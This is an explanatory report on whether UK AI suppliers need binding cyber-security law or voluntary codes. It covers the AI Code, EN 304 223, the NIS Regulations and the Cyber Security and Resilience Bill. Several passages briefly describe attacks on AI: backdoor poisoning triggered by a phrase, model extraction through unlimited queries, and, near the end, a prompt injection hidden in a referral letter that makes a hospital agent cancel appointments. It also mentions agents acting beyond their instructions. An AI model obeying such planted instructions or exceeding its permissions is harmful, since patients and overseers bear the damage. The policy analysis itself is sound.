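# Binding cyber-security law or voluntary codes for AI suppliers in the UK

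## What is the dispute about, and which AI suppliers does it concern?

No UK Act of Parliament imposes security duties on companies specifically for supplying artificial intelligence (AI). Since 31 January 2025 the government has asked these companies to follow a voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice (the Code), a set of baseline measures for protecting AI systems against attack. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has since turned the Code into a European standard, EN 304 223. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (the Bill) would tighten the legal duties of essential services such as energy and health care, and extend them to some of the firms those services depend on. Ministers introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons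 considered Lords amendments to it on 24 November 2026. The Lords were due to consider it again on 7 December.

People disagree about whether this arrangement is enough. One side wants Parliament to put enforceable security duties on AI suppliers themselves. The other wants suppliers to follow a voluntary code and an international standard, while the law binds the essential services that rely on those suppliers.

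### Three kinds of AI supplier

An AI supplier is any firm that provides others with an AI model, or a product or service built on one. The term covers very different businesses. Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that drafts letters to patients. A model developer trained the underlying language model. An application firm, perhaps with thirty staff, wrote the software around it, connected it to the hospital's appointment system and decided which records it may open. A hosting company owns the servers that run the model. A single group can fill all three roles. Google, for example, develops the Gemini models, sells products built on them and rents out cloud computing.

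Each business controls different weak points. Only the model developer can check what went into the training data. The application firm usually uses a finished model over the internet and cannot look inside it, but it decides whether the assistant may send a letter before a human has read it. The hosting company controls who can access the servers, but it cannot tell whether someone tampered with the model before it arrived.

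A rule that suits one kind of AI supplier can fail to cover another. A duty to vet training data has no effect on an application firm that trained no models. A duty on cloud computing providers covers the hosting company but may not cover the developer that rents its machines. A duty to issue security updates works for a developer that runs its own model, but much less well for one that publishes its model for anyone to download, because that developer cannot update the downloaded copies.

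Contracts also create a difficulty because the firm best able to fix a flaw may not be the one that pays for it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations are often less powerful and less able to spot the risk. The committee examined discrimination, privacy and redress, so its finding is not direct evidence about hacking, but a developer can use the same contract terms for security failures.

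### Security of AI and cyber risk from AI

The term "AI security" covers two dangers. The first is an attack on an AI system, and protection against it is the security of AI. In backdoor data poisoning, for example, an attacker plants doctored pages in a model's training text so that the model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears, then does what the attacker wants. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, has run a large study of such poisoning, according to a June answer on the website of UK Parliament (2026). AISI has also staged mock attacks on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and found tens of thousands of vulnerabilities in sectors including finance and health care.

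The second danger is cyber risk from AI, which is harm that attackers do to other systems with AI's help, or that AI agents do by acting beyond their instructions. For example, a gang might use a model to find a security flaw in a water company's network and write the program that exploits it. Nobody has attacked the model, and it works as its developer built it.

The Code deals only with the first danger. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which wrote the Code, set this limit in the consultation that preceded it. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* confined the work to risks to AI and left "the cyber security risks that stem from AI" to other parts of government. An AI supplier could therefore follow the Code in full and do little to hinder the gang at the water company.

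Much of the argument in 2026 has been about the second danger. In September peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, as Kelly reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (2026). On 12 October the Minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks, and that the government was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Both attackers and defenders can use AI to search for flaws in software. In two pilot programmes described in the same statement, government staff used it to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 code repositories in 18 departments.

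A week later the government tabled a Bill amendment on AI cyber incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how such incidents occur and prevent repeats. Some parliamentarians do distinguish between the two dangers. In a question recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins asked ministers about their priorities for the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, listing the cyber security of AI models and the use of AI in attacks as separate items. The government's reply promised details later and addressed neither.

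The two dangers sometimes overlap. If an attacker hijacks the hospital's assistant and uses its access to reach patient records, a failure in the security of AI has become a cyber risk from AI. Measures in the Code are relevant to that case, but much less so to a criminal who rents or downloads a capable model.

### How a code, a standard and a statute differ

The two sides also disagree about which instrument to use. The table compares the Code, the standard developed from it, and the main existing UK cyber-security law, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations).

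| Instrument | Who must comply | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code (the Code) | Nobody; the government asks firms to follow it | The firm itself | No legal penalty |
| Technical standard (EN 304 223) | Nobody, unless a contract or a law demands it | The firm, an auditor it hires, or a customer | A lost certificate or sale; a claim for damages if the firm promised compliance in a contract |
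| Law with a regulator (NIS Regulations) | Every organisation that meets the legal definition | A public regulator with powers to inspect and to demand information | An order to put things right, or a fine of up to £17 million |

A voluntary code relies on firms wanting to look good or avoid trouble. DSIT hoped that developers would use the Code to stand out from competitors by showing their commitment to security. They have that incentive only if customers ask about security and can tell a firm that follows the Code from one that only claims to.

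A standard makes that easier because it states requirements in a form outsiders can test. In an answer published on 11 June, a minister told MPs that EN 304 223 sets baseline requirements for both developers and deployers of AI (UK Parliament, 2026). A large customer can write such a standard into its contracts, leaving a supplier that wants the business little choice but to meet it.

Parliament can also build a standard into law. Under the UK's rules for smart home devices, for example, a manufacturer can meet its legal duties by following the relevant parts of an earlier ETSI standard. So binding law would not have to replace the Code. A future statute could make parts of EN 304 223 compulsory for some suppliers and leave the standard optional for the rest.

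### The NIS Regulations as they stand

The Bill would amend the NIS Regulations, which put a European Union directive into UK law in 2018. The Regulations bind operators of essential services, which provide energy, transport, health care, drinking water or digital infrastructure above certain size thresholds. For a water supplier, the threshold is 200,000 people served. The Regulations also bind relevant digital service providers, which run online marketplaces, search engines or cloud computing services. Small digital firms are exempt, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.

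Both groups must take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage the risks to the networks and systems behind their services, and to limit the damage from incidents. The law contains no fixed list of controls for essential services. Regulators mostly judge operators against the Cyber Assessment Framework, a set of outcomes drawn up by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security.

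An organisation must report an incident to its regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, but only if the incident has a significant effect on the service (or a substantial effect, for digital providers). If an intruder spends months inside a water company's network, copying files but switching nothing off, the company may not have to report it. Business Quarter reports that the Bill would extend the duty to significant incidents that have not yet disrupted anything.

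Enforcement is split among a dozen regulators. Ofgem and the energy department share responsibility for energy, the Drinking Water Inspectorate oversees water in England, and the Information Commissioner supervises the digital providers. The NCSC gives advice and helps with incidents but does not issue fines.

Cyber-security law applies unevenly to AI suppliers. A large hosting company that sells cloud computing already has duties. An application firm has them if its product counts as a cloud computing service and the firm is not too small. The position of a model developer that sells access to a chatbot is unclear. According to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, tabled an amendment to probe whether the Bill's definition of a relevant digital service includes large language models and chatbots.

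The Regulations affect other suppliers only indirectly, when a hospital or power company passes on its own duty through a contract. This arrangement can fail badly, as it did in June 2024, when criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for the NHS in south-east London, and locked its files. According to a speech in the Commons second-reading debate, reproduced on the website Westminster Brief, the attack delayed 11,000 appointments and forced hospitals to suspend blood transfusions. Synnovis was not an AI supplier, but a hospital that relied on an AI product would depend on the firm selling it in much the same way. The Bill would address such cases by regulating more of the suppliers in between, including data centres and larger IT contractors.

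### Other law that already applies

In February 2026 a member of the Lords asked how effective cyber-security legislation was against AI threats. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister for cyber security, replied that rules on data protection, competition, equality and online safety already apply to AI systems, and pointed to a voluntary code for software vendors (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Of the four areas of law she named, only data protection contains a general duty to keep systems secure.

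The UK General Data Protection Regulation requires any organisation that handles personal data, for itself or for a client, to protect it to a level that suits the risk. The organisation in charge of the data must report a breach to the Information Commissioner within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A firm that handles the data for a client must instead tell the client without undue delay. The most serious failures can bring fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. All three kinds of AI supplier can fall under this law. But it covers only personal data, so it may not apply when a thief copies a developer's model or when an attacker poisons a model that controls pumps at a waterworks.

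Product security law is narrower. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 covers consumer devices that connect to the internet, such as smart speakers and cameras. Manufacturers may not ship them with a universal default password, and they must give the public a way to report flaws and state how long security updates will last. The Act covers a speaker with a built-in AI assistant but not a chatbot on a website. DSIT notes that the Act built on a voluntary code of practice from 2018.

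The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. A hosting company or a model developer could in principle qualify. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes hacking a crime whether or not the attacker uses AI, but it imposes no duties on the firm whose model the attacker used.

UK law also does not generally settle who pays when insecure software lets an attacker in. In the October 2026 budget, the government promised a consultation in 2027 on who should be liable. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, calls this the first formal pledge of its kind by a British government and notes that ministers have not said which department will run the consultation.

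### Who answers for the Code and the Bill

That last uncertainty is partly the result of a government reorganisation. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT within days. The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026) reports that cyber policy went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), science to the business department, and AI policy, together with AISI, to the Cabinet Office. This separated AI security work from the cyber brief for the first time.

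DCMS is fairly clearly responsible for the Bill. It called it "our" Bill in a September newsletter (DCMS, 2026), and Burnham reappointed Baroness Lloyd, who was already steering the Bill through the Lords, to a post in that department. But Narayan announced in a Cabinet Office statement in October that the government was considering how to strengthen the Bill against AI risks. Narayan's job spans the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Penketh in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*.

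It is less clear which department now owns the Code. *Machinery of Government changes*, the UK government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, assigns AI strategy and AISI to the Cabinet Office but does not mention the Code. DSIT's cyber security team and its funding moved to DCMS, so DCMS is the likely owner. But the Code is as much about AI as about cyber security, so one could argue that it belongs to the Cabinet Office. If someone poisoned the model behind a hospital's AI assistant, the experts on poisoning would be in the Cabinet Office, the cyber policy team in DCMS, and the hospital's regulator in the health department.

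## What does the voluntary code ask of AI suppliers, and does anything make them follow it?

DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers an AI system from design to disposal. It sets out 13 principles across five stages, with 72 provisions under the principles. The table gives one requirement from each stage.

| Stage | Principles | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
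| Design | 1 staff awareness; 2 secure design; 3 threats and risks; 4 human responsibility | Give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems |
| Development | 5 assets; 6 infrastructure; 7 supply chain; 8 documentation; 9 testing | Put every model or application through a security assessment before release |
| Deployment | 10 communication with users | Tell users how the system will use and store their data |
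| Maintenance | 11 updates; 12 monitoring | Log what the system and its users do |
| End of life | 13 disposal | Securely delete data and settings when retiring a model |

DSIT gave most of this work to three roles. A developer creates or adapts an AI model or system. A system operator deploys an AI system in its own infrastructure or for a client under contract. A data custodian controls access to the data the system needs and maintains the integrity of that data. One organisation can hold several roles.

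When a hospital buys an AI assistant to draft letters, the company that trained the language model is a developer under the Code. The firm that built the assistant around that model is also a developer, and if it installs the assistant for the hospital, it is a system operator too. The hospital is a system operator and, for its patient records, a data custodian. A hosting company that only rents out servers has no role under the Code, and DSIT relies on the hosting company's customers to write suitable security terms into their cloud contracts. Firms that only resell other companies' models are probably outside the Code.

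In the Code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The Code is voluntary, so a firm can ignore a requirement, but it cannot then honestly claim to follow the Code. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and 23 are recommendations only. Some of the recommendations are important. System operators must test a system before they deploy it, but the Code only recommends that they use independent testers. They must also keep logs, but the Code only recommends that they analyse them for signs of an attack.

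Many of the requirements are also loosely worded. Developers must provide security updates "where possible" and give confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, "proportionate" protection. DSIT chose this wording deliberately because it did not want the Code to be prescriptive (*Government response on AI cyber security*, 2025). Both a thirty-person firm and Google can therefore use the Code, but two suppliers can claim to follow it while protecting their systems very differently.

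### Two principles in practice

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives examples for each provision and covers four kinds of organisation, including one that builds a chatbot on another company's model and one that sells access to its own model. It does not explain how to check whether a firm complies, so a customer would have to decide what evidence to ask for.

Principle 6 covers infrastructure. To follow it, the firm behind the hospital's assistant would first review who can reach the assistant's instructions, its connection to the language model and the records it draws on, then restrict access to the staff who need it. If outside software can send requests to the assistant through an application programming interface (API), the firm must guard against abuse, for instance by capping requests per minute. An attacker who can send unlimited queries may be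 able to copy a model by studying its answers.

The firm must also keep its development work separate from the live service, and ETSI suggests using synthetic data for tests. It must publish a policy that tells outsiders how to report flaws. It must also write, test and maintain plans for handling and recovering from incidents. In ETSI's example, a chatbot company whose model provider goes offline switches to a backup model or, failing that, to pre-written replies.

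As evidence, the firm could show the hospital its access lists, record of blocked requests, published reporting policy and notes from a rehearsal of the recovery plan. The rehearsal notes are probably the strongest evidence, because a firm can easily write a plan without testing it.

Principle 8, on documentation, falls mainly on developers. The company that trained the language model must keep an audit trail of the model's design and maintenance plans. For training text taken from public sources, it must record the source, how it obtained the text and how the model uses it. It must also release a cryptographic hash for any model component it makes available to others. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if someone alters the file, so a hosting company can use it to check that it received the model the developer sent.

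If researchers discover that attackers tampered with a set of medical web pages last March, a developer that logged the address and collection date of every page it collected can check whether those pages went into its model. Without a log, it can only guess. Logging doesn't prevent poisoning, and DSIT accepts that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

The evidence here would be the log, the published hashes and a dated history of changes to the model's standing instructions. But developers only "should" record addresses and dates and give customers the design documents; neither is required. A developer can therefore meet every requirement of principle 8 without showing the hospital anything about its training data.

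### From consultation to European standard

DSIT based the Code on guidelines the NCSC published in November 2023. DSIT consulted on a draft from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and received 123 responses, about two-thirds of them from organisations. Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80% supported the plan for a voluntary code leading to a global standard, and 11% opposed it. Each of the 12 draft principles had between 83% and 90% support.

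DSIT cited this support when it declined to make the requirements compulsory. The figures are weak evidence for that decision, because DSIT asked whether people agreed with its two-part plan, not whether they preferred it to binding law. Someone who wanted legislation could still welcome a code as a first step, and some respondents did favour compulsory requirements later. Those who opposed the plan often did so because they wanted compulsory requirements immediately.

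Respondents were less happy with the draft's level of detail. Only 45% thought it was sufficient, while 32% thought it was not. In response, DSIT commissioned an implementation guide, written by a security architect at the IT company Kainos. It also added the thirteenth principle, on disposal, and replaced the term "data controller" with "data custodian" because "data controller" already has a specific meaning in data protection law.

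DSIT then took the Code and the guide to ETSI. On 23 April 2025, ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification, TS 104 223. The guide followed in May as a technical report, TR 104 128. ETSI next put the specification through the approval procedure for a full European standard, which ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. The procedure drew on national standards bodies in more than 30 countries, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). ETSI adopted the standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December, and ETSI (2026) announced it on 14 January 2026.

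ETSI's standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), differs little from the Code and has the same 13 principles and 72 provisions. ETSI added notes that link the roles to the European Union's AI Act. For example, a developer can be a "provider" under that Act.

The new status mostly affects other standards. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse EN 304 223 and to withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. A supplier that sells in several European countries should therefore have to meet one baseline instead of several. ETSI also expects the status to make the standard more widely adopted and more credible.

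ETSI's standard EN 304 223 does not create a legal duty. Under EU law, a firm that meets certain standards can be presumed to comply with a particular law, but only after the European Commission has formally listed the standard for that purpose. ETSI describes EN 304 223 as "positioned to support" the AI Act's cyber-security provisions, which is a weaker claim than saying it gives firms that presumption. The Estonian standards body's entry for it, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated directive or regulation. The AI Act is also EU law, so it matters to UK suppliers mainly if they sell in the EU.

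DSIT promised in January 2025 to update the Code to mirror the ETSI standard, and in July 2026 it was still promising to do so "shortly". The two are so similar that the delay probably makes little practical difference, but a customer drafting a contract now would do better to cite the standard rather than the Code.

### What could give the Code force?

Customers can demand compliance in their contracts, and the Code encourages them to press their suppliers to follow it. A developer or system operator that uses an outside provider must carry out due diligence on it and "should" ensure that it follows the Code. In principle, the hospital would press the application firm, which would press the model developer.

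The last link, the contract between a customer and its model provider, is the weakest because a firm with thirty staff can rarely dictate terms to a large developer. In one of ETSI's examples, a chatbot company changes model provider after the old one refuses to put security terms in the contract. Switching works only if another provider will accept those terms.

The government has more bargaining power as a buyer. It already requires many of its contractors to hold Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic measures such as access control and software updates. It does not appear to have made the Code or EN 304 223 a general condition of public contracts. In a May 2026 newsletter, DSIT (2026) invited companies to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge, which commits them to requiring Cyber Essentials across their supply chains but includes no commitment on the AI Code. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*,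 a guide to cyber-security law, describes government policy as moving towards standards and procurement, so this could change.

Certification would help buyers who lack the expertise to judge a supplier themselves. It needs an agreed test, which ETSI planned to provide in a further document, TS 104 216. In January 2026 the trade association techUK reported that this document was still in development (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*). Until a common test is in use, an auditor can check a supplier against EN 304 223, but two auditors might accept quite different evidence.

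Insurers could also ask AI suppliers whether they meet the standard, and charge less to those that do. There is no clear public evidence that UK insurers do this, and they have little reason to offer a discount for a claim they cannot easily verify.

The courts could also push suppliers to follow the Code, though more slowly. If a customer sues an AI supplier for negligence after an attack, the judge will ask whether the supplier took reasonable care. A published standard such as the Code is useful evidence of what a careful firm does, but the judge need not treat it as decisive. No UK court appears to have used the Code this way so far. The Information Commissioner could use it when judging whether a firm has met its security duty under data protection law. Following the Code would help a supplier's defence but would not guarantee its success. In its UK edition of another AI document, CEN-CENELEC's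 *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), the British Standards Institution includes a general warning that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

For now, then, pressure to follow the Code comes mainly from customers who choose to ask for it.

### How many suppliers follow it?

Nobody has published a count of the AI suppliers that follow the Code or the standard. DSIT set up surveys to evaluate two related codes, on cyber governance and software security, but does not appear to have done so for this one.

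DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) comes closest to measuring uptake. The research firm Pye Tait surveyed 50 AI security providers between November 2025 and January 2026. These companies sell services such as security testing to organisations that build or use AI, so most of them advise AI suppliers and users rather than supply AI themselves. Of the 50, 92% had heard of the Code and 86% had heard of the standard. Half said they referred to the Code when creating or selling services, and said so before the interviewers had mentioned it.

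Those are high figures for a document about a year old. But firms that sell AI security could be expected to know the government's code on it, and their awareness is little guide to their clients'. Only 16% said they brought up the Code with clients. Providers that knew of the Code rated its likely influence on their own services at an average of 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, and some thought it mainly confirmed what they already did. About half (51%) said legislation would encourage them to expand their services, while 70% said client demand would. Legislation would bring these firms business, so their support for it deserves somewhat less weight.

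Evidence from ordinary businesses is less encouraging. In the government's 2025–26 breaches survey, 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of those, 76% had no cyber-security practices in place to manage the risks, according to DSIT. A third had no plans to introduce any, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Some of these businesses were only considering AI and had nothing to protect yet, so the 76% figure overstates the number of exposed systems. It is also mostly about AI suppliers' customers rather than the suppliers, but a customer with no AI security practices is unlikely to ask a supplier about EN 304 223.

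IFF Research (2025) interviewed businesses for DSIT in January and February 2024 about how they secured AI, and the results fed into the Code. This survey could have served as a baseline, but there has been no comparable survey of AI suppliers since, so nobody can tell whether the Code has changed what suppliers do.

### The promised law on the most powerful models

The government originally planned to supplement voluntary measures with legislation. In the foreword to the January 2025 response, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems", a manifesto commitment that ministers had repeated in the King's Speech of July 2024. The law would build on voluntary commitments that companies had made at the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits, and strengthen the role of the AI Safety Institute, now AISI.

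Parliament had still not passed such a law by early December 2026, and AISI continued to test advanced models by agreement with their developers. DSIT had presented the Code as part of a wider programme that included this legislation. Without it, developers of the most powerful models face fewer legal duties than the government had planned when it chose a voluntary code.

The promised law would not have applied to most AI suppliers. It would almost certainly have excluded the firm that sells the hospital its assistant, though it might have covered the developer of the underlying model. The law was also about the safe development of AI, and Kyle did not say whether it would include duties to protect models from theft or poisoning.

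## Which AI suppliers would the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill bind?

The Bill that ministers introduced in November 2025 regulates firms according to the service they provide, whether or not that service involves AI. An AI supplier could qualify as a data centre operator, a managed service provider or a cloud computing provider, or a regulator could designate it as a critical supplier. The law firm Travers Smith notes in *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* that the Bill covers companies providing relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established. In October 2026 the government proposed adding a clause directed at AI itself.

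### Four ways to come under the Bill

Data centres would become an essential service, like energy and water. The Bill would cover centres with a rated IT load (the most power they can supply to the computers inside) of at least 1 megawatt, enough for roughly a hundred AI servers with eight chips each. The threshold rises to 10 megawatts if the operator runs the centre only for its own business. Baroness Kidron proposed letting the communications regulator, Ofcom, include smaller centres whose failure could seriously affect the economy or daily life (UK Parliament).

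The bill's data centre rules mainly affect hosting companies. A model developer with its own large UK data centre would also be covered, but one that rents space in someone else's would not. The operator must protect the systems that keep the centre running, including power, cooling and physical security, but has no duty to check whether a customer's model is poisoned.

A managed service provider looks after another organisation's IT under contract, for instance by monitoring or maintaining it, and connects to that organisation's systems to do so. The Bill covers only medium-sized and large providers, using the same size test that exempts small digital firms from the NIS Regulations. An application firm of that size could qualify if it also maintains the hospital systems its product runs on. A firm that only sells subscriptions to an AI tool probably would not qualify, and neither would most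 model developers.

When these providers manage risks, they must have regard to the state of the art, which includes the AI tools that attackers may use, according to the committee debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026). A large IT contractor that sells no AI would therefore have to prepare for AI-assisted hacking, while the developer of the AI model the attackers use might have no duties under the Bill.

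The cloud route is the least certain. The NIS Regulations already cover services that give customers access to a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources, and the Bill keeps the core of that definition. It exempts small firms here too. Renting out servers clearly meets the definition, but it is less clear whether offering a model that customers query over the internet does. The model runs on a shared pool of chips, the developer adds capacity as demand grows, and software sold as an online service can already count as cloud computing. But the customer receives answers and cannot put the developer's chips to other uses.

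The Bill leaves unsettled which AI suppliers it would bind. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that, to probe the point, Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition. The answer may depend on who sells the model. Amazon, which is plainly a cloud provider, offers Anthropic's Claude models through its cloud platform, but Anthropic also sells them directly, and its own status is doubtful.

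The fourth route has no size threshold. A regulator may designate a firm as a critical supplier if the firm meets all of these conditions:

- It supplies goods or services directly to an essential service, a relevant digital service provider or a managed service provider.
- It relies on network and information systems to do so.
- An incident affecting those systems could disrupt the customer's service.
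- That disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or on the day-to-day functioning of society in some part of the UK.

The minister, Narayan, told MPs that size is an imperfect proxy for risk, but he defended the exemption for small firms because regulators can still designate smaller providers that matter as critical suppliers (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026)). This is a reasonable answer for a small firm that many hospitals depend on. It works less well further up the supply chain, because the word "directly" excludes a developer that sells only to the application firm.

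Designation as a critical supplier would not at first bring a fixed set of security duties either, because the Bill leaves ministers to write those duties in secondary legislation. In evidence to MPs, PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, objected to this lack of baseline duties.

### Reports, fines and ministerial powers

Data centres, cloud providers and managed service providers would have to manage their security risks much as essential services do now. The larger change is in reporting. After learning of a significant incident, they would have 24 hours to send their regulator a first notice and 72 hours to send a full report, with copies to the NCSC. They would also have to warn customers whom the incident is likely to harm. A hospital could then learn of a break-in at its hosting company even if its contract did not require the company to disclose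 it.

Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that the government had widened the reporting test again in September 2026 by adding to the data that providers must consider. Howse also reported that ministers were considering whether to take powers to limit access to AI systems that gravely threaten national security.

The Bill as introduced has two levels of fine. For more serious failures, such as neglecting security or failing to report an incident, the maximum is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For lesser ones it is £10 million or 2%. A developer with a turnover of £10 billion could face a fine of £400 million, compared with £17 million under the present Regulations. *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, by Whitehead, Gardener and colleagues at the law firm Hogan Lovells, compares the UK maximum with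 that of NIS 2, the equivalent EU directive, which it puts at €10 million or 2% of global turnover.

Ministers would gain a separate power to give directions when a threat to a regulated organisation's systems endangers national security. They could, for example, order a power company to disconnect a piece of software. The maximum fine for disobeying would be £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover. Ministers could direct only regulated organisations and their regulators, so they could not give orders to an AI supplier outside the Bill, but they could order its regulated customers to stop using its product.

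Some directions may be secret. The Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer asked in committee whether Parliament would still have a way to scrutinise directions that ministers had redacted, and the minister said yes. Spencer raised that answer on a point of order two weeks later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026).

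Ministers could also issue a statutory code of practice, separate from the voluntary AI Code, explaining how to meet the duties. A regulated firm that departed from it would not automatically break the law, but a regulator or court could take the departure into account. Ministers could use the statutory code to point regulated firms to EN 304 223, which would give the AI standard some legal weight without a new Act.

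The government could extend the regulations to other sectors later through secondary legislation. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)* records a minister explaining that Part 3 allows this. A future government could arguably use this power to add model developers if they became important enough to daily life.

In August 2026 the government also proposed a possible ban on buying from risky vendors. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) linked the proposal to rising attacks on critical infrastructure. Such a ban would put the duty on the buyer, so it could keep an AI product out of a power station even if the product's developer had no presence in the UK.

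### The government's AI clause

In the written statement of 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the Bill could protect against AI cyber risks and "loss of control", meaning AI systems that escape human direction. The statement gave three examples: identifying and reporting near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations, and investigating AI incidents so that others could learn from them. Spencer had proposed something similar in February, an amendment that would have made new kinds of failure in machine-learning systems a factor in incident reporting, even where someone had prevented the damage (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026)).

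None of Narayan's three examples is a general duty on developers to make their models secure. Ministers still relied on cooperation to test advanced models. They had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the US government to keep AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models, and AISI was by then evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan nevertheless argued that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own products.

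The government tabled its new clause on 19 October. Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. The government also proposed to allow information to be shared abroad only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States.

Elle Smith, who opposes the clause, describes much broader powers. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), Smith argues that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their models. Ministers could also impose sanctions, for which Smith gives no figure, on companies that did not comply. Smith argues that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could come under the Bill as a critical supplier. This could apply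 even to a developer that publishes an open-weight model for others to download and run.

The two accounts are compatible because the government described its aim, to understand AI incidents and prevent repeats, while Smith described the most that ministers might do with the power. Investigators could learn little about why an AI agent misbehaved without a right to information from its developer. But a power broad enough to obtain that information could also support much more intrusive testing, and its limits would depend heavily on the secondary legislation.

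Smith's two main worries need qualifying. The Bill already applied to foreign companies before October, so the change would be in what ministers could ask of them. The test for critical suppliers is also narrower than Smith suggests, at least in the Bill as introduced. A developer that sells an energy company access to its model may well meet the test, but one that once published a free model would struggle to, because it is not continuing to supply the energy company and an attack on its own systems would not affect copies already downloaded. Smith is therefore right about open-weight models only if the new clause relaxes that test.

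Legal powers over foreign suppliers are also weaker in practice than in law. A regulator can fine an American developer with a London office and British customers, but it has little power over a laboratory that has no UK business and posts models online.

### The votes in Parliament

The government tabled its own AI clause after both Houses had completed committee stage, when they normally examine a Bill line by line. MPs finished that stage on 24 February 2026 and passed the Bill on 16 June, according to UK Parliament. On 16 June they also rejected, by 255 votes to 77, a proposal to make the government publish a strategy on reliance on foreign technology (Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)). At the Lords committee sittings in early September, about six weeks before the government tabled its clause, ministers refused to bring AI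 vendors as such into the Bill.

Smith slightly overstated the case in expecting the Lords debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to scrutinise the clause in either House. The Commons must also consider any amendments the Lords make, though MPs usually deal with a long list of them in one debate. Pressure for a stronger Bill continued. *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reported that, on 16 November, the Lords National Resilience Committee urged ministers to widen the scope of cyber-security regulation and give regulators enough resources to enforce it.

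When MPs considered the Lords amendments on 24 November, they rejected amendment (a) to Lords Amendment 33 by 278 votes to 93. Labour MPs cast 275 of the votes against it, Conservatives cast 86 of the votes for it, and no Liberal Democrats voted. The voting record, Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026), does not describe either amendment, so the result is poor evidence of what MPs thought about regulating AI.

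A Bill returns to the Lords at this stage if the Commons has rejected or altered something peers agreed. On 7 December peers were due to decide whether to accept the Commons' position, insist on their own or propose a compromise. Both Houses must normally agree on the same text before a Bill can become law.

### A hospital's AI agent

Suppose the hospital's letter-drafting assistant becomes an agent that can also book and cancel appointments. A British application firm with thirty staff built it on an American developer's model, which the agent reaches over the internet. The agent runs on servers in a 5-megawatt UK data centre. An attacker hides instructions in a referral letter, and the agent follows them and cancels 400 appointments.

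The table shows the duties each organisation would have. The last column assumes that Smith has read the new clause correctly and that ministers have made the necessary secondary legislation.

| Organisation | The Code (voluntary) | Bill as introduced | Bill with the AI clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Limit the agent's permissions, test it and keep logs | Manage the risk; report a significant incident within 24 and 72 hours | The same, and possibly report near misses |
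| Application firm | Build, test and monitor the agent securely | Nothing, unless a regulator designates it | Possibly help investigate the incident |
| Data centre operator | Nothing, if it only rents out servers | Protect the centre; report significant incidents there | Much the same |
| American developer | Test and document the model | Unclear; security and reporting duties if its service counts as cloud computing | Possibly test the model or admit inspectors |

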